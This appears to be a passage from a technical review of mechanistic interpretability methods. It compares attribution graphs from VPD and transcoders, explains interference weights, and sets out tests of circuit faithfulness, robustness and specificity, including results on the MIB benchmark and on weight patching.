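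VPD differs from Ameisen and colleagues' method mainly in what the calculation holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values on the prompt, replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features, and add error nodes, like those in Marks and colleagues' sparse feature circuits, to make up for whatever the features miss. Because everything nonlinear between features is frozen or replaced, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. VPD's edges are only local estimates when they pass through neurons or attention, and a saturated softmax can make them far too small.

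Freezing attention makes transcoder graphs exact, but it also means they can't explain why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out the interesting step, in which the model presumably attends to whatever followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the model picked option B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified the correct answer.

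VPD graphs include query and key pieces, so they can capture part of this. In the bracket example, attention in layer 1 carries information about "<" to the position of "v". There it helps activate a query piece in layer 2 that matches key pieces for opening brackets, which brings over more information about "<". Removing the graph's layer 2 attention output pieces at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer distinguish which kind was needed.

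### Pruning by influence

A transcoder graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank its nodes by their influence on the output along all paths. They first take the absolute values of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

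$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose a logit has incoming edges of $6$ from feature P and $-2$ from feature Q. Dividing their absolute values by the total gives 0.75 and 0.25. If feature R supplies 80% of P's input and has no other connections, its influence on the logit is $0.8\times0.75 = 0.6$. R therefore ranks above Q, although it has no direct edge to the logit. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or activations alone.

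Researchers choose how much to prune the graph. Its completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. Unlike VPD's pruning, this method doesn't run the model with the discarded parts removed, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the remaining parts could produce the output.

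Even a pruned graph usually takes considerable work to read. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the researchers grouped similar features by hand. Their simplified diagram has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect the word affects the output mainly by changing the attention weights, which the graph doesn't explain.

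### Why the model predicts "her"

The most detailed VPD example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To do this, it has to predict a pronoun and use the fact that "princess" is female. Bushnaq and colleagues learned separate importance values for this prediction, penalising both the total importance and any loss of probability for "her". Only subcomponents that already had some importance on the prompt could remain.

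Two pathways make the largest positive contributions to "her".

One path carries information about gender. At "princess", the piece 0.mlp.up:327 activates 0.mlp.down:3473, which responds to female names and words about women but also in some unrelated contexts, such as scientific text. This feeds a value piece in layer 3, and attention carries the information forward to "lost", where the output piece 3.attn.o:281 promotes "her". The key and query pieces are important on almost every token, so this step seems to use the model's general previous-token attention rather than anything specific to princesses or pronouns.

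The other pathway starts at "lost". Pieces in layer 0 that respond to verbs activate 2.mlp.up:401, the verb piece discussed earlier. That piece activates 2.mlp.down:773, which is important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other things.

Removing 3.attn.o:281 from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". This is good evidence for the gender pathway because it doesn't depend on how the team pruned the graph. It also suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default. The graph for "The prince lost his crown" also supports this. In a six-piece version, the pieces that replace the gender pathway are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the team ran the princess sentence with only those six pieces, the model predicted "his".

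### What the small and large graphs explain

Six pieces can produce "her" with everything else removed, but 150 remain when the prediction must also hold under random and harmful masks. The table gives the probability of "her" for each graph under different masks.

| Graph | Importance values as masks | Random masks | Harmful masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

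The six pieces correspond almost exactly to the two pathways described above. They also produce "her" for "The lady lost her crown", again with a probability of 0.895. So the small graph explains one way these words can lead to "her", but not everything the prediction depends on. Pruning with random masks alone left 14 pieces and didn't fix this, since harmful masks again reduced the probability to below 0.0005.

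The 150-piece graph comes closer to listing everything the prediction depends on, including pieces that suppress competing words. It is still incomplete, since masks chosen to harm the prediction reduce its probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The search for these masks took only four steps, so a longer search would probably find masks that reduce the probability further. Most of the 150 pieces also remain unexplained, because the team traced only the strongest pathways.

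Neither graph explains why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 rather than something close to 1. Pruning rewarded a high probability for "her", so both graphs give it a higher probability than the full model does. To explain the 0.586, the researchers could prune to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word after "lost", which their method allows.

In the bracket example, the smaller type of graph could mislead someone about a whole stage of the calculation. Removing the layer 1 attention output pieces at "v" from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. But removing them from the 158-piece bracket graph, with importance values as masks, left the probability at about 1. A researcher who relied on that test would conclude that layer 1 attention doesn't matter. With harmful masks, the same removal left a probability of 0.021.

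A six-piece graph may be enough to give a quick idea of how a prediction could arise, but only the larger graph is much use for supporting a claim that some part of the model was not involved.

### Groups of parts that work together

Some of the 150 pieces belong together. In the bracket graph, a value piece in layer 1 and two in layer 2 are all important mainly on left angle brackets, so a researcher could treat them as one component that spans two layers.

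Bushnaq and colleagues find such groups by asking which grouping gives the shortest description of the pieces that were important on each token. They count a piece as important if $g$ is above 0.01, and a group as important if any of its pieces is. With $k$ groups, the cost is

$$\sum_i s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\,r_i\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is important and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in it. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to name a group. The other term is the cost of describing the group's contents, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters.

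Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha = 1$. Two single pieces are each important on 100 tokens. Keeping them separate takes $2\times100\times(10+1) = 2{,}200$ bits. If they are always important on the same tokens, merging them reduces the total to about $100\times(10+2) = 1{,}200$ bits. If they are never important together, the merged group is important on 200 tokens and takes about 2,400 bits, so keeping them separate is better. In this example, merging saves bits if more than about a sixth of each piece's important tokens are shared with the other.

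The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing from the few merges that give the shortest description in bits. It continues until only one group is left, and the researchers then go back to the point where merging stopped saving bits. They haven't tuned $\alpha$ carefully. They seldom used the groups in their analyses because single subcomponents were often clear enough.

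Transcoder graphs need grouping for a different reason. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature that promoted "during" did so only in some contexts. Grouping features by hand solves this for one graph, but it takes a lot of work and makes it hard to check whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts.

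### Comparing ten measures of similarity

Shared importance is only one possible reason to group two pieces. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ten similarity measures on 20 decompositions of small networks whose parameters show which pieces belong to the same mechanism. It scores the resulting groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if they match the known mechanisms perfectly and about 0 if they do no better than chance.

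Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity would do best. This measure compares pieces through gradients of the network's output, so it groups pieces that change the output in similar ways. The prediction was wrong:

| Similarity measure | Average agreement with known mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Shared importance, using the full range of $g$ | 0.992 |
| Shared importance, counting $g$ above 0.1 as important | 0.976 |
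| Shared importance, counting $g$ above 0.01 as important | 0.761 |
| K-FAC, which also takes the parameters into account | 0.248 |
| Tangent field, another gradient-based measure | 0.211 |
| Conditional Fisher similarity | 0.096 |
| Shuffled data | −0.001 |
| Fisher similarity | −0.012 |
| Hellinger similarity | −0.014 |
| Gradient measure with the direction removed | −0.021 |

Two pieces can have similar effects on an output even if they belong to different mechanisms that respond to different inputs, which may be why Fisher similarity did so badly. The lowest cutoff, 0.01, is the default in Bushnaq and colleagues' grouping method. Given its result here, that default may be too low, although networks this small are weak evidence about a language model.

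The near-perfect score has other limits. Mayner gave the clustering method the correct number of groups, which nobody knows for a real model. In five of the decompositions, the comparison left out output matrices that failed a quality check. Shared importance also depends on good importance values. It scored about 0 on 27 artificial decompositions where these values carried no useful signal, while Fisher similarity scored 0.36.

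The 67-million-parameter language model has no known mechanisms to compare the groups with, so Mayner instead tested how much the model's predictions worsened when it ran with only some of the groups. With 1,024 groups, predictions worsened less when the groups were based on shared importance than when they were based on K-FAC, tangent fields or Fisher similarity. The groups based on shared importance also captured particular behaviours better. After "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups selected for shared importance restored 99.9% of the log-probability of "her" that the model lost with all groups off, while those based on K-FAC and tangent fields restored almost none.

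However, removing the groups based on shared importance also disturbed predictions on unrelated text much more. Some of these groups may matter to nearly everything the model does, in which case removing them would affect "her" even if they represented nothing about pronouns. The results support using shared importance to form groups, but they don't show that each group in the language model is a separate mechanism.

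### Connections that hold across inputs

The princess and prince graphs share 95 pieces at the same positions, including those that detect "lost" and promote a pronoun. Comparing graphs can lead to a more general description, but it could take a huge number of prompts. Averaging each edge over a large body of text is more direct. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by adding up a pair's attributions and adjusting for how often the source is important and how active the target usually is. An edge that is $+5$ on half of the inputs and $-5$ on the other half averages to zero, so they also compute a version that ignores the sign.

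*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* points out that such averages lose the information about any single input. Transcoders make it possible to separate the part of a connection that depends on the input from the part that doesn't. For a direct connection that doesn't pass through attention, the edge is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, and only the source's activation $a_s$ changes from one input to the next. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the dot product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder direction. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a parameter. In principle, one could read the model's general rules from these weights without running it on any text.

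This has worked in narrow areas. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were connected to features for answers ending in 5. Elsewhere, they found most of the virtual weights difficult to understand.

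One likely cause is interference. Suppose a network has to copy three features using only two dimensions, and it stores them along the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The virtual weight from the first feature to the third is the dot product of their directions, 0.6. The task doesn't require this connection, but three directions in two dimensions can't all be at right angles. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two small networks from different starting points and found that the weights the task needed tended to agree, while the interference weights did not. In a more realistic version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so a researcher couldn't remove the interference by ignoring small weights.

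Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was a main reason for studying one prompt at a time. If a weight's source is inactive on the prompt, its edge is zero, however large the weight.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for its MLP block and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million. They then scored weights in two ways.

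Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. This approximates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. Helpfulness is the average rise in cross-entropy loss when the weight is removed:

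$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf 1_{j}\big].$$

The term $\mathbf 1_j$ is 1 if $j$ is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. A positive value means the weight improves the predictions.

An invented weight with $w = 2$ and $s = 1$ shows how the scores differ:

| Probability of the token | How often it comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.43 |
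| 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 | −0.37 |
| 0.0001 | never | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |

The weight is equally large in all three rows, but it hardly matters in the last row because other parts of the model already make the token very unlikely.

In one real case, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful, but it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place, among other plausible endings in capitals.

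Large weights are misleading for some features but not others. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text correctly promote pieces of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights promote Arabic script, and ranking by effectiveness moves these down. Some harmful weights remain among the effective ones, but the most effective weights in the team's sample were helpful.

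Effectiveness can also reveal inputs that suppress a feature. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, yet its weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Its strongest negative weights come from other white space, such as spaces. Attention provides similar input at all of these tokens, and the negative weights keep the feature off everywhere except at line breaks. A researcher who looked only for large positive weights would focus on the feature's connections to positions in the text, whose effects mostly cancel.

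These scores make parts of the model easier to read, but the whole is still far too large. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raises the loss by only 0.01, but about 99 million remain, 34 times the model's parameter count. Removing 99% seriously degrades the model. From a sample of 7,765 weights, Turner and colleagues estimate that nearly half of all virtual weights are helpful on average and that 2.4% account for 90% of the total benefit. That 2.4% is still about 8 million weights, and removing many weights at once could have effects that the estimate doesn't capture.

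They conclude that researchers need to find better parts to connect, since a better filter won't solve the problem. Using VPD's pieces as the parts won't automatically remove interference, because the virtual weights between them would have it too. Another option is to train for few connections from the start. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which any two features are either connected or not, so nobody has to choose a cutoff afterwards.

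Filtering by helpfulness also removes harmful weights, which are still part of how the model works and may cause its mistakes on some inputs. Filtering by effect on the output keeps these weights, so it is better suited to explaining such mistakes. Olah and colleagues suspect that research on AI safety can mostly ignore interference weights, but they say this needs serious scrutiny, partly because such weights may help explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network.

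### Influence without the function

A further objection applies to attribution graphs even if every edge is accurate. An edge gives the strength of an influence on one input, but not the rule by which the source affects the target. Consider two ways of combining $a = 2$ and $b = 3$:

$$y = ab \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = 3a + 2b - 6.$$

Suppose one rule computes $y$ by multiplying activations $a$ and $b$, and another computes it by adding weighted values of $a$ and $b$ and subtracting 6. On one input, both rules give 6, and activation times gradient gives edges of 6 from $a$ and 6 from $b$. Setting either activation to zero reduces $y$ to 0 under both rules. But if both activations double, the first rule gives 24 and the second gives 18. The graph is the same for both rules, so it isn't enough to predict the output on a different input.

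Bushnaq and colleagues accept this objection. They say nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone, so their explanations of "her" and ">" are incomplete. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia similarly treats attribution graphs as hypotheses that researchers should test by altering the model.

On a single prompt, the objection applies less to transcoder graphs, because each feature's input is a known sum passed through a known activation function. However, these rules describe the transcoder, which may not work the same way as the MLP blocks it replaces. They also hold only while the attention weights stay fixed.

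For VPD, the difficulty arises only in the output matrices of MLP and attention blocks, because neurons or attention come between their pieces and the earlier ones. An MLP output piece could in principle depend on a complicated combination of every piece in the block's input matrix. By contrast, pieces that read directly from the residual stream receive only a sum of what earlier pieces wrote there, apart from rescaling.

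Bushnaq and colleagues have some evidence that the combinations are simpler than this. For each pair of pieces in an MLP input matrix, they measured how much the two connect to the same neurons and how often both have a large activation times importance on the same token. Most pairs in layer 0 scored far below 1, the score of a piece paired with itself. Many of the high scores were between pieces in the same group, or involved a few pieces that overlap with almost everything. If this holds more widely, researchers could work out the rules for small sets of pieces separately. But the measure is crude, and it doesn't show how much these interactions affect the output.

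## Testing whether the weighting is faithful

A list of important parts or an attribution graph can make sense and still describe the network incorrectly. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation the network performs. Nobody knows that computation in advance for a real language model, so researchers usually test explanations indirectly, by removing some parts, keeping others, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

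In the formulas below, $N$ is the set of all parts in the network, and $C$ is the set that a method marks as important, often called a circuit. $M(S)$ is the chosen output when a run keeps only the parts in $S$ and sets the rest to a baseline value. $N\setminus C$ is the set of parts outside $C$.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the output. Removing almost anything does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set $R$ from outside it that has the same number of parts of each type:

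$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(N\setminus R) - \text{acc}(N\setminus C)}{\text{acc}(N)} .$$

Here acc is the model's accuracy on the task. If the intact model is always right, removing $R$ leaves an accuracy of 80%, and removing $C$ leaves 30%, then the necessity is 0.5.

A piece can pass this test without doing anything specific to the task. In Bushnaq and colleagues' example of closing the bracket in "< u , v", removing all but one of the graph's attention output pieces in layer 3 lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one, 3.attn.o:806, essentially destroys the prediction. The researchers think this piece mainly sets the typical size of the activations, which many later pieces rely on, so it is probably necessary for nearly everything else the model does too.

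A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the output by itself. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input. For a sentence that should end in "Mary", the corrupted input swaps the two names' roles, so that the rest of the model favours "John". If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is sufficient. The usual score is the faithfulness ratio $f(C)$, which Marks and colleagues used for their feature circuits. It equals 1 when the circuit does as well as the full model.

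A circuit can be sufficient and still lack parts that the model needs. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer 1 attention output pieces from their bracket graph, the probability of ">" stayed near 1, but removing the same pieces from the full model cut it from 0.547 to 0.015.

The likely reason is that using $g$ as the mask switches off every piece with an importance of 0, including those that promote other tokens. With few of those left, the model can predict ">" on much weaker evidence. The mistake showed up under harmful masks, which partly restored the missing pieces. Removing the layer 1 pieces from the intact model also reveals it, and takes only one more run.

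### Completeness, minimality and robustness

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the output depends on. The best-known test removes the same parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and checks that the two still agree:

$$M(C\setminus K)\approx M(N\setminus K)\quad\text{for every } K\subseteq C .$$

This test can reveal a missing backup, such as $b$ in the earlier example $y=\max(a,b)$, but a circuit of 20 parts has more than a million subsets. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues report that researchers seldom run the test because it is complex and resource-intensive, and that no definitive way to verify completeness had emerged.

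Even the full test can miss parts that cancel. Let $y = a+b-c$, with $a=5$ and $b=c=3$, and suppose the circuit contains only $a$. The circuit and the whole network both output 5, and both output 0 when $a$ is removed, so the circuit is necessary, sufficient and complete by these definitions. But deleting only $b$, which is outside the circuit, lowers $y$ from 5 to 2.

A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous parts. In practice, researchers look for the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen score. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues use a binary search over sizes, from a single connection up to 5% of all connections, to find the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the model's performance. This kind of search can miss a whole mechanism. If a model solves eight examples in ten one way and the rest another way, a circuit with only the first mechanism may reach 80%, and the search will then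 leave out the second.

VPD is based on the requirement of robustness, which means that the output should stay the same for every combination of masks that leaves the important pieces in place.

In the cancelling example, the circuit containing only $a$ fails this test, because a mask that keeps $b$ and removes $c$ raises $y$ from 5 to 8. But an explanation that gives every piece an importance of 1 passes despite being useless, because every mask is then 1 and the output doesn't change. A robustness result therefore means little without the number of important pieces.

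### Searching for harmful masks

To look for combinations that break this rule, Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary like the one in VPD's training. Each mask is again $m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$, and the adversary chooses every $r_c$. It can therefore remove a piece with $g=0$ completely but can't change a piece with $g=1$. It also controls how much of the remainder $\Delta$ stays in the weights.

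The search method is projected gradient ascent. The adversary starts with some values of $r$, runs the masked model, and measures the KL divergence $D$ from the original output. A backward pass then shows how $D$ would change with each $r_c$. The adversary moves every $r_c$ in the direction that increases $D$ and clips the result to the allowed range:

$$r_c \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(r_c+\eta\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial r_c}\right),$$

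where $\eta$ is the step size. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

In the cancelling example with $g_a=1$ and $g_b=g_c=0$, the masked output is $5+3r_b-3r_c$. The damage is the squared change in $y$, which is 0.09 at the starting values $r_b=0.6$ and $r_c=0.5$. The gradients there are $1.8$ and $-1.8$, so one step of gradient ascent with step size 0.1 moves the values to 0.78 and 0.32 and raises the damage to 1.9. The next step overshoots, and clipping to $[0,1]$ gives $r_b=1$ and $r_c=0$, the worst possible masks, with a damage of 9.

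If the search had started with $r_b=r_c$, both gradients would have been zero and the search would never have moved. The test can therefore prove that a decomposition is fragile but not that it is robust, because a low score may only mean that the adversarial search was poor.

The team ran the adversary on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, for up to 320 steps. The last column of the table shows what each divergence would mean for a token to which the original model gives a probability of 1.

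| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output | Probability left for a token that was certain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 25.3 | about $10^{-11}$ |
| 320 | 40.2 | about $10^{-18}$ |

After 320 steps, the adversary does more than half as much damage as zeroing all the decomposed matrices, without changing any piece whose importance is 1.

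During training, the adversary makes only three updates on each batch of text, but it keeps its values of $r$ from one batch to the next. The evaluation starts with new values every time because the values from training might be stuck where the adversary can no longer find much damage. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search method relatively primitive. A better one would probably find the same damage in fewer steps, so researchers can't use "20 steps" as a standard for other adversaries.

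### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness. Networks in superposition may contain many small circuits that are idle on a given input but still add a little noise. These could behave like the 100 pieces in the earlier example, whose small effects normally cancel but change a logit by 5 when an adversary keeps only the positive half. Requiring complete robustness would then mean counting the idle circuits as important, which would make the explanation much longer and arguably less informative.

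As a compromise, they make the adversary use the same $r_c$ for a piece in every text of the batch. If a different half of the pieces is positive in each text, masks that change the logit by 5 in one text typically change it by only about 0.5 in another. The adversary then gains little from noise and has to find faults that affect many texts. The results in the table include this restriction, so noise specific to single texts is unlikely to account for all the damage.

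The team has not settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals someone might realistically make. Suppose an engineer wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by masking pieces that are important only in texts about biology. The edited model should behave as before on other texts. An adversary could probably find a mask that changes its behavior on those texts, but the engineer is unlikely to pick that mask by chance.

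This is a sensible standard for a planned edit, because researchers can test that edit and similar ones directly. It gives weaker support for the claim that a part of the model was not involved in an output, because that claim also covers removals nobody has planned, and the results after 160 and 320 steps show that some of these are disastrous. Reporting the damage at several search lengths, as this team did, seems more useful than setting a single pass mark.

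### Networks with known answers

Every test so far uses the network's own behaviour as the standard. Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanisms they already know. Parameter decomposition passed this test on several toy networks, as described earlier. These networks are tiny, and researchers often chose them because their mechanisms were easy to describe.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic version of this test in *MIB*. They trained a model to do the indirect object task through a circuit they had specified in advance. The method being tested then scores every connection in the model. The measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection inside the planted circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

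Integrated gradients on activations scored highest, at 0.81, and attribution patching scored 0.73. Patching each connection exactly, one at a time, scored 0.28, which is worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method may have done poorly because it was slow, which limited them to fewer examples. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

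### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The planted circuit is one part of MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark's main circuit tests use four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, on the indirect object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The method being tested ranks the model's parts or connections, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model. For each circuit, it replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a matched input and calculates the faithfulness ratio $f$.

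If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit favours the correct answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how much that preference differs from the full model's, so 0 is best. If $f$ is 2 for half of the range and 0 for the other half, CPR is 1, which looks like a perfect match, but CMD is also 1, which is worse than random. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

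The table gives some of Mueller and colleagues' results. All the methods in it rank connections.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD | Colour questions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
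| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of vectors, without any intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Most of the causal estimates are far better than random. The last method checks only whether the vector one part writes resembles the vector the next part reads. Its circuits score poorly on CMD, but it recovers the planted circuit as well as integrated gradients on inputs does. Recovering a known circuit is evidently different from preserving a model's behaviour.

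A newer learned mask, from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), now leads the benchmark. The method gives each part a score and picks a random budget $k$ at every training step. The mask for part $i$ is $\sigma(s_i+c_k)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $c_k$ is chosen so that the masks add up to $k$. If three parts have scores of 2, 0 and $-2$, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a budget of 2. The method replaces the masked share of each part with its value on a matched input, runs the model, and adjusts the scores to improve the answer. Because the budget keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size.

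In September 2026 this method had an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This is a big improvement at finding parts that promote the right answer, but it also shows a flaw in CPR. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. CMD is the average distance of this ratio from 1, which can't be smaller than the distance of the average ratio from 1. The same circuits must therefore have an average CMD of at least 4.6, while random circuits score about 0.7, so the leading circuits are worse than random ones at copying the model's behaviour. The method can train on other objectives, so this is a fault of the target more than of the technique.

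Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise that CPR has no upper limit, and they identify a second problem. The score gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of the score, while circuits with under 1% account for less than a hundredth. A random ranking scores about 0.25 simply because a circuit that includes every connection works. They therefore propose compactness, which gives small circuits much more weight and checks only whether the circuit prefers the right answer. On this measure, their standard method beats integrated gradients for some kinds of parts and does slightly worse for others.

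None of these scores measures robustness, because the benchmark tests only one combination of kept and removed parts at each size. A method could therefore do well on every task and still hide parts that cancel each other out.

### Whether circuits recur and belong to one task

A circuit that passes these tests may still reveal little about a particular task. Li and Subramani studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task and science questions. They used 1,000 examples per task and, for each example, took the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these sets.

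Consistency and specificity are two new measures of the circuits. Consistency is the share of each example's set that the task's circuit covers. Specificity compares the drop in accuracy on a task after removing its own circuit with the average drop after removing the other tasks' circuits.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
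|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks recur from example to example, but when they are found with integrated gradients, removing the addition circuit harms addition barely more than removing another task's circuit does. The circuits for different tasks are largely the same, with an average overlap of 0.56 (shared parts divided by all the parts in either circuit). Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belong to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks.

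Neuron circuits, by contrast, are much more specific, but few neurons recur. The indirect object task is an exception. Removing its neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged, probably because attention heads do most of the computation for this task. Dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B are about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The low consistency of neurons is a problem for describing a single circuit for science questions, but less of a problem for explaining one output. A question about volcanoes and one about digestion may well depend on different neurons, and weighting each input separately allows for this.

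The lack of specificity is more serious, because a large effect doesn't show that a part is specific to the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared parts may be general machinery, such as MLP blocks that turn tokens into a useful form. The model needs this machinery, but editing one of these blocks to change how the model adds will probably change much else.

The choice of estimator also matters, and in this study it changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. When circuits are made of heads and MLP blocks, those from integrated gradients and RelP for the same task overlap by only 0.23 on average, while integrated-gradients circuits for different tasks overlap by 0.56. Researchers who claim that certain parts matter should check that the claim holds under another estimator, or at least name the one they used.

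### Parts that pass on a result

A part can also have a large effect because it relays what another part computed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that a module may look critical when it only collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. Patching its activation then shows where a signal takes effect, but not which weights produced it.

Their test compares a base model with a version of it that has had further training, here to follow instructions. They copy one part's weights from the trained model into the base model and leave the input unchanged. If $F$ measures how closely the model's internal state matches the state associated with following the instruction, the part's score is

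$$\frac{F(\text{base with the part's trained weights})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained})-F(\text{base})},$$

averaged over inputs.

Suppose a source computes $s=w_s x$ and a relay computes the output, $r=w_r s$. The trained and base models both have $w_r=3$, but $w_s$ is 2 in the trained model and 0 in the base model. With $x=1$, the trained model therefore outputs 6 and the base model outputs 0. Copying the source's weight into the base model restores the 6, while copying the relay's weight changes nothing because the models share it. Copying the relay's activation also restores the 6, which makes the ability appear to reside in the relay even though only the source's weight differs.

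Sun and colleagues used this method to find likely sources of instruction following in early layers, attention heads in the middle that gather and route the signal, and later parts that turn it into text. They rightly describe the sources as candidates, because the test can find only what the extra training changed and can miss abilities that need several changes at once. For example, if the base model also had $w_r=0$, copying either weight alone would restore nothing.

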